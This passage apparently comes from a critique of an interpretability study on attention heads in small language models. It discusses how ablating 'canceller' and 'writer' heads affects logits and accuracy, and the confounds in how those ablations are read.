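| modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.25 |
| modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.26 |

In the first row, removing each group of heads separately changes $R$ by at least a quarter of a nat, but removing all 14 heads at once produces no average change. An experimenter who ran only the joint removal might conclude that the heads did nothing. The near-perfect cancellation depends on what replaces the heads' outputs, because the joint effect is clearly negative when they are replaced with average outputs.

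Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, can also select mostly one group. In the hierarchical task, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. In the modular task, they included 1 of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers. The same procedure could therefore give opposite results on two similar tasks.

Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Wang takes this as evidence that the cancellers make the models worse at following the rule, but a shift towards the more common label could also raise accuracy. If the number pairs and rules are equally likely, the condition holds for about 39% of pairs in the hierarchical task and 29% in the modular one. A model that always gave the label for pairs that don't meet the condition would therefore score 61%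 and 71%. The intact models scored between 54.6% and 60.8%, and no ablation brought any of them to 71% on the modular task. Separate accuracies for labels A and B would show whether removing cancellers improves rule-following or only changes which label the model prefers.

The heads' roles also vary with the task. Wang took the heads that acted as cancellers in the smallest model's hierarchical task and removed them on prompts that asked for opposites. The correct answer's logit fell by 1.56 nats, so the heads had apparently supported the answer there. But the test measured only that logit, so part of the drop could reflect lost support for adjectives in general rather than for the correct one.
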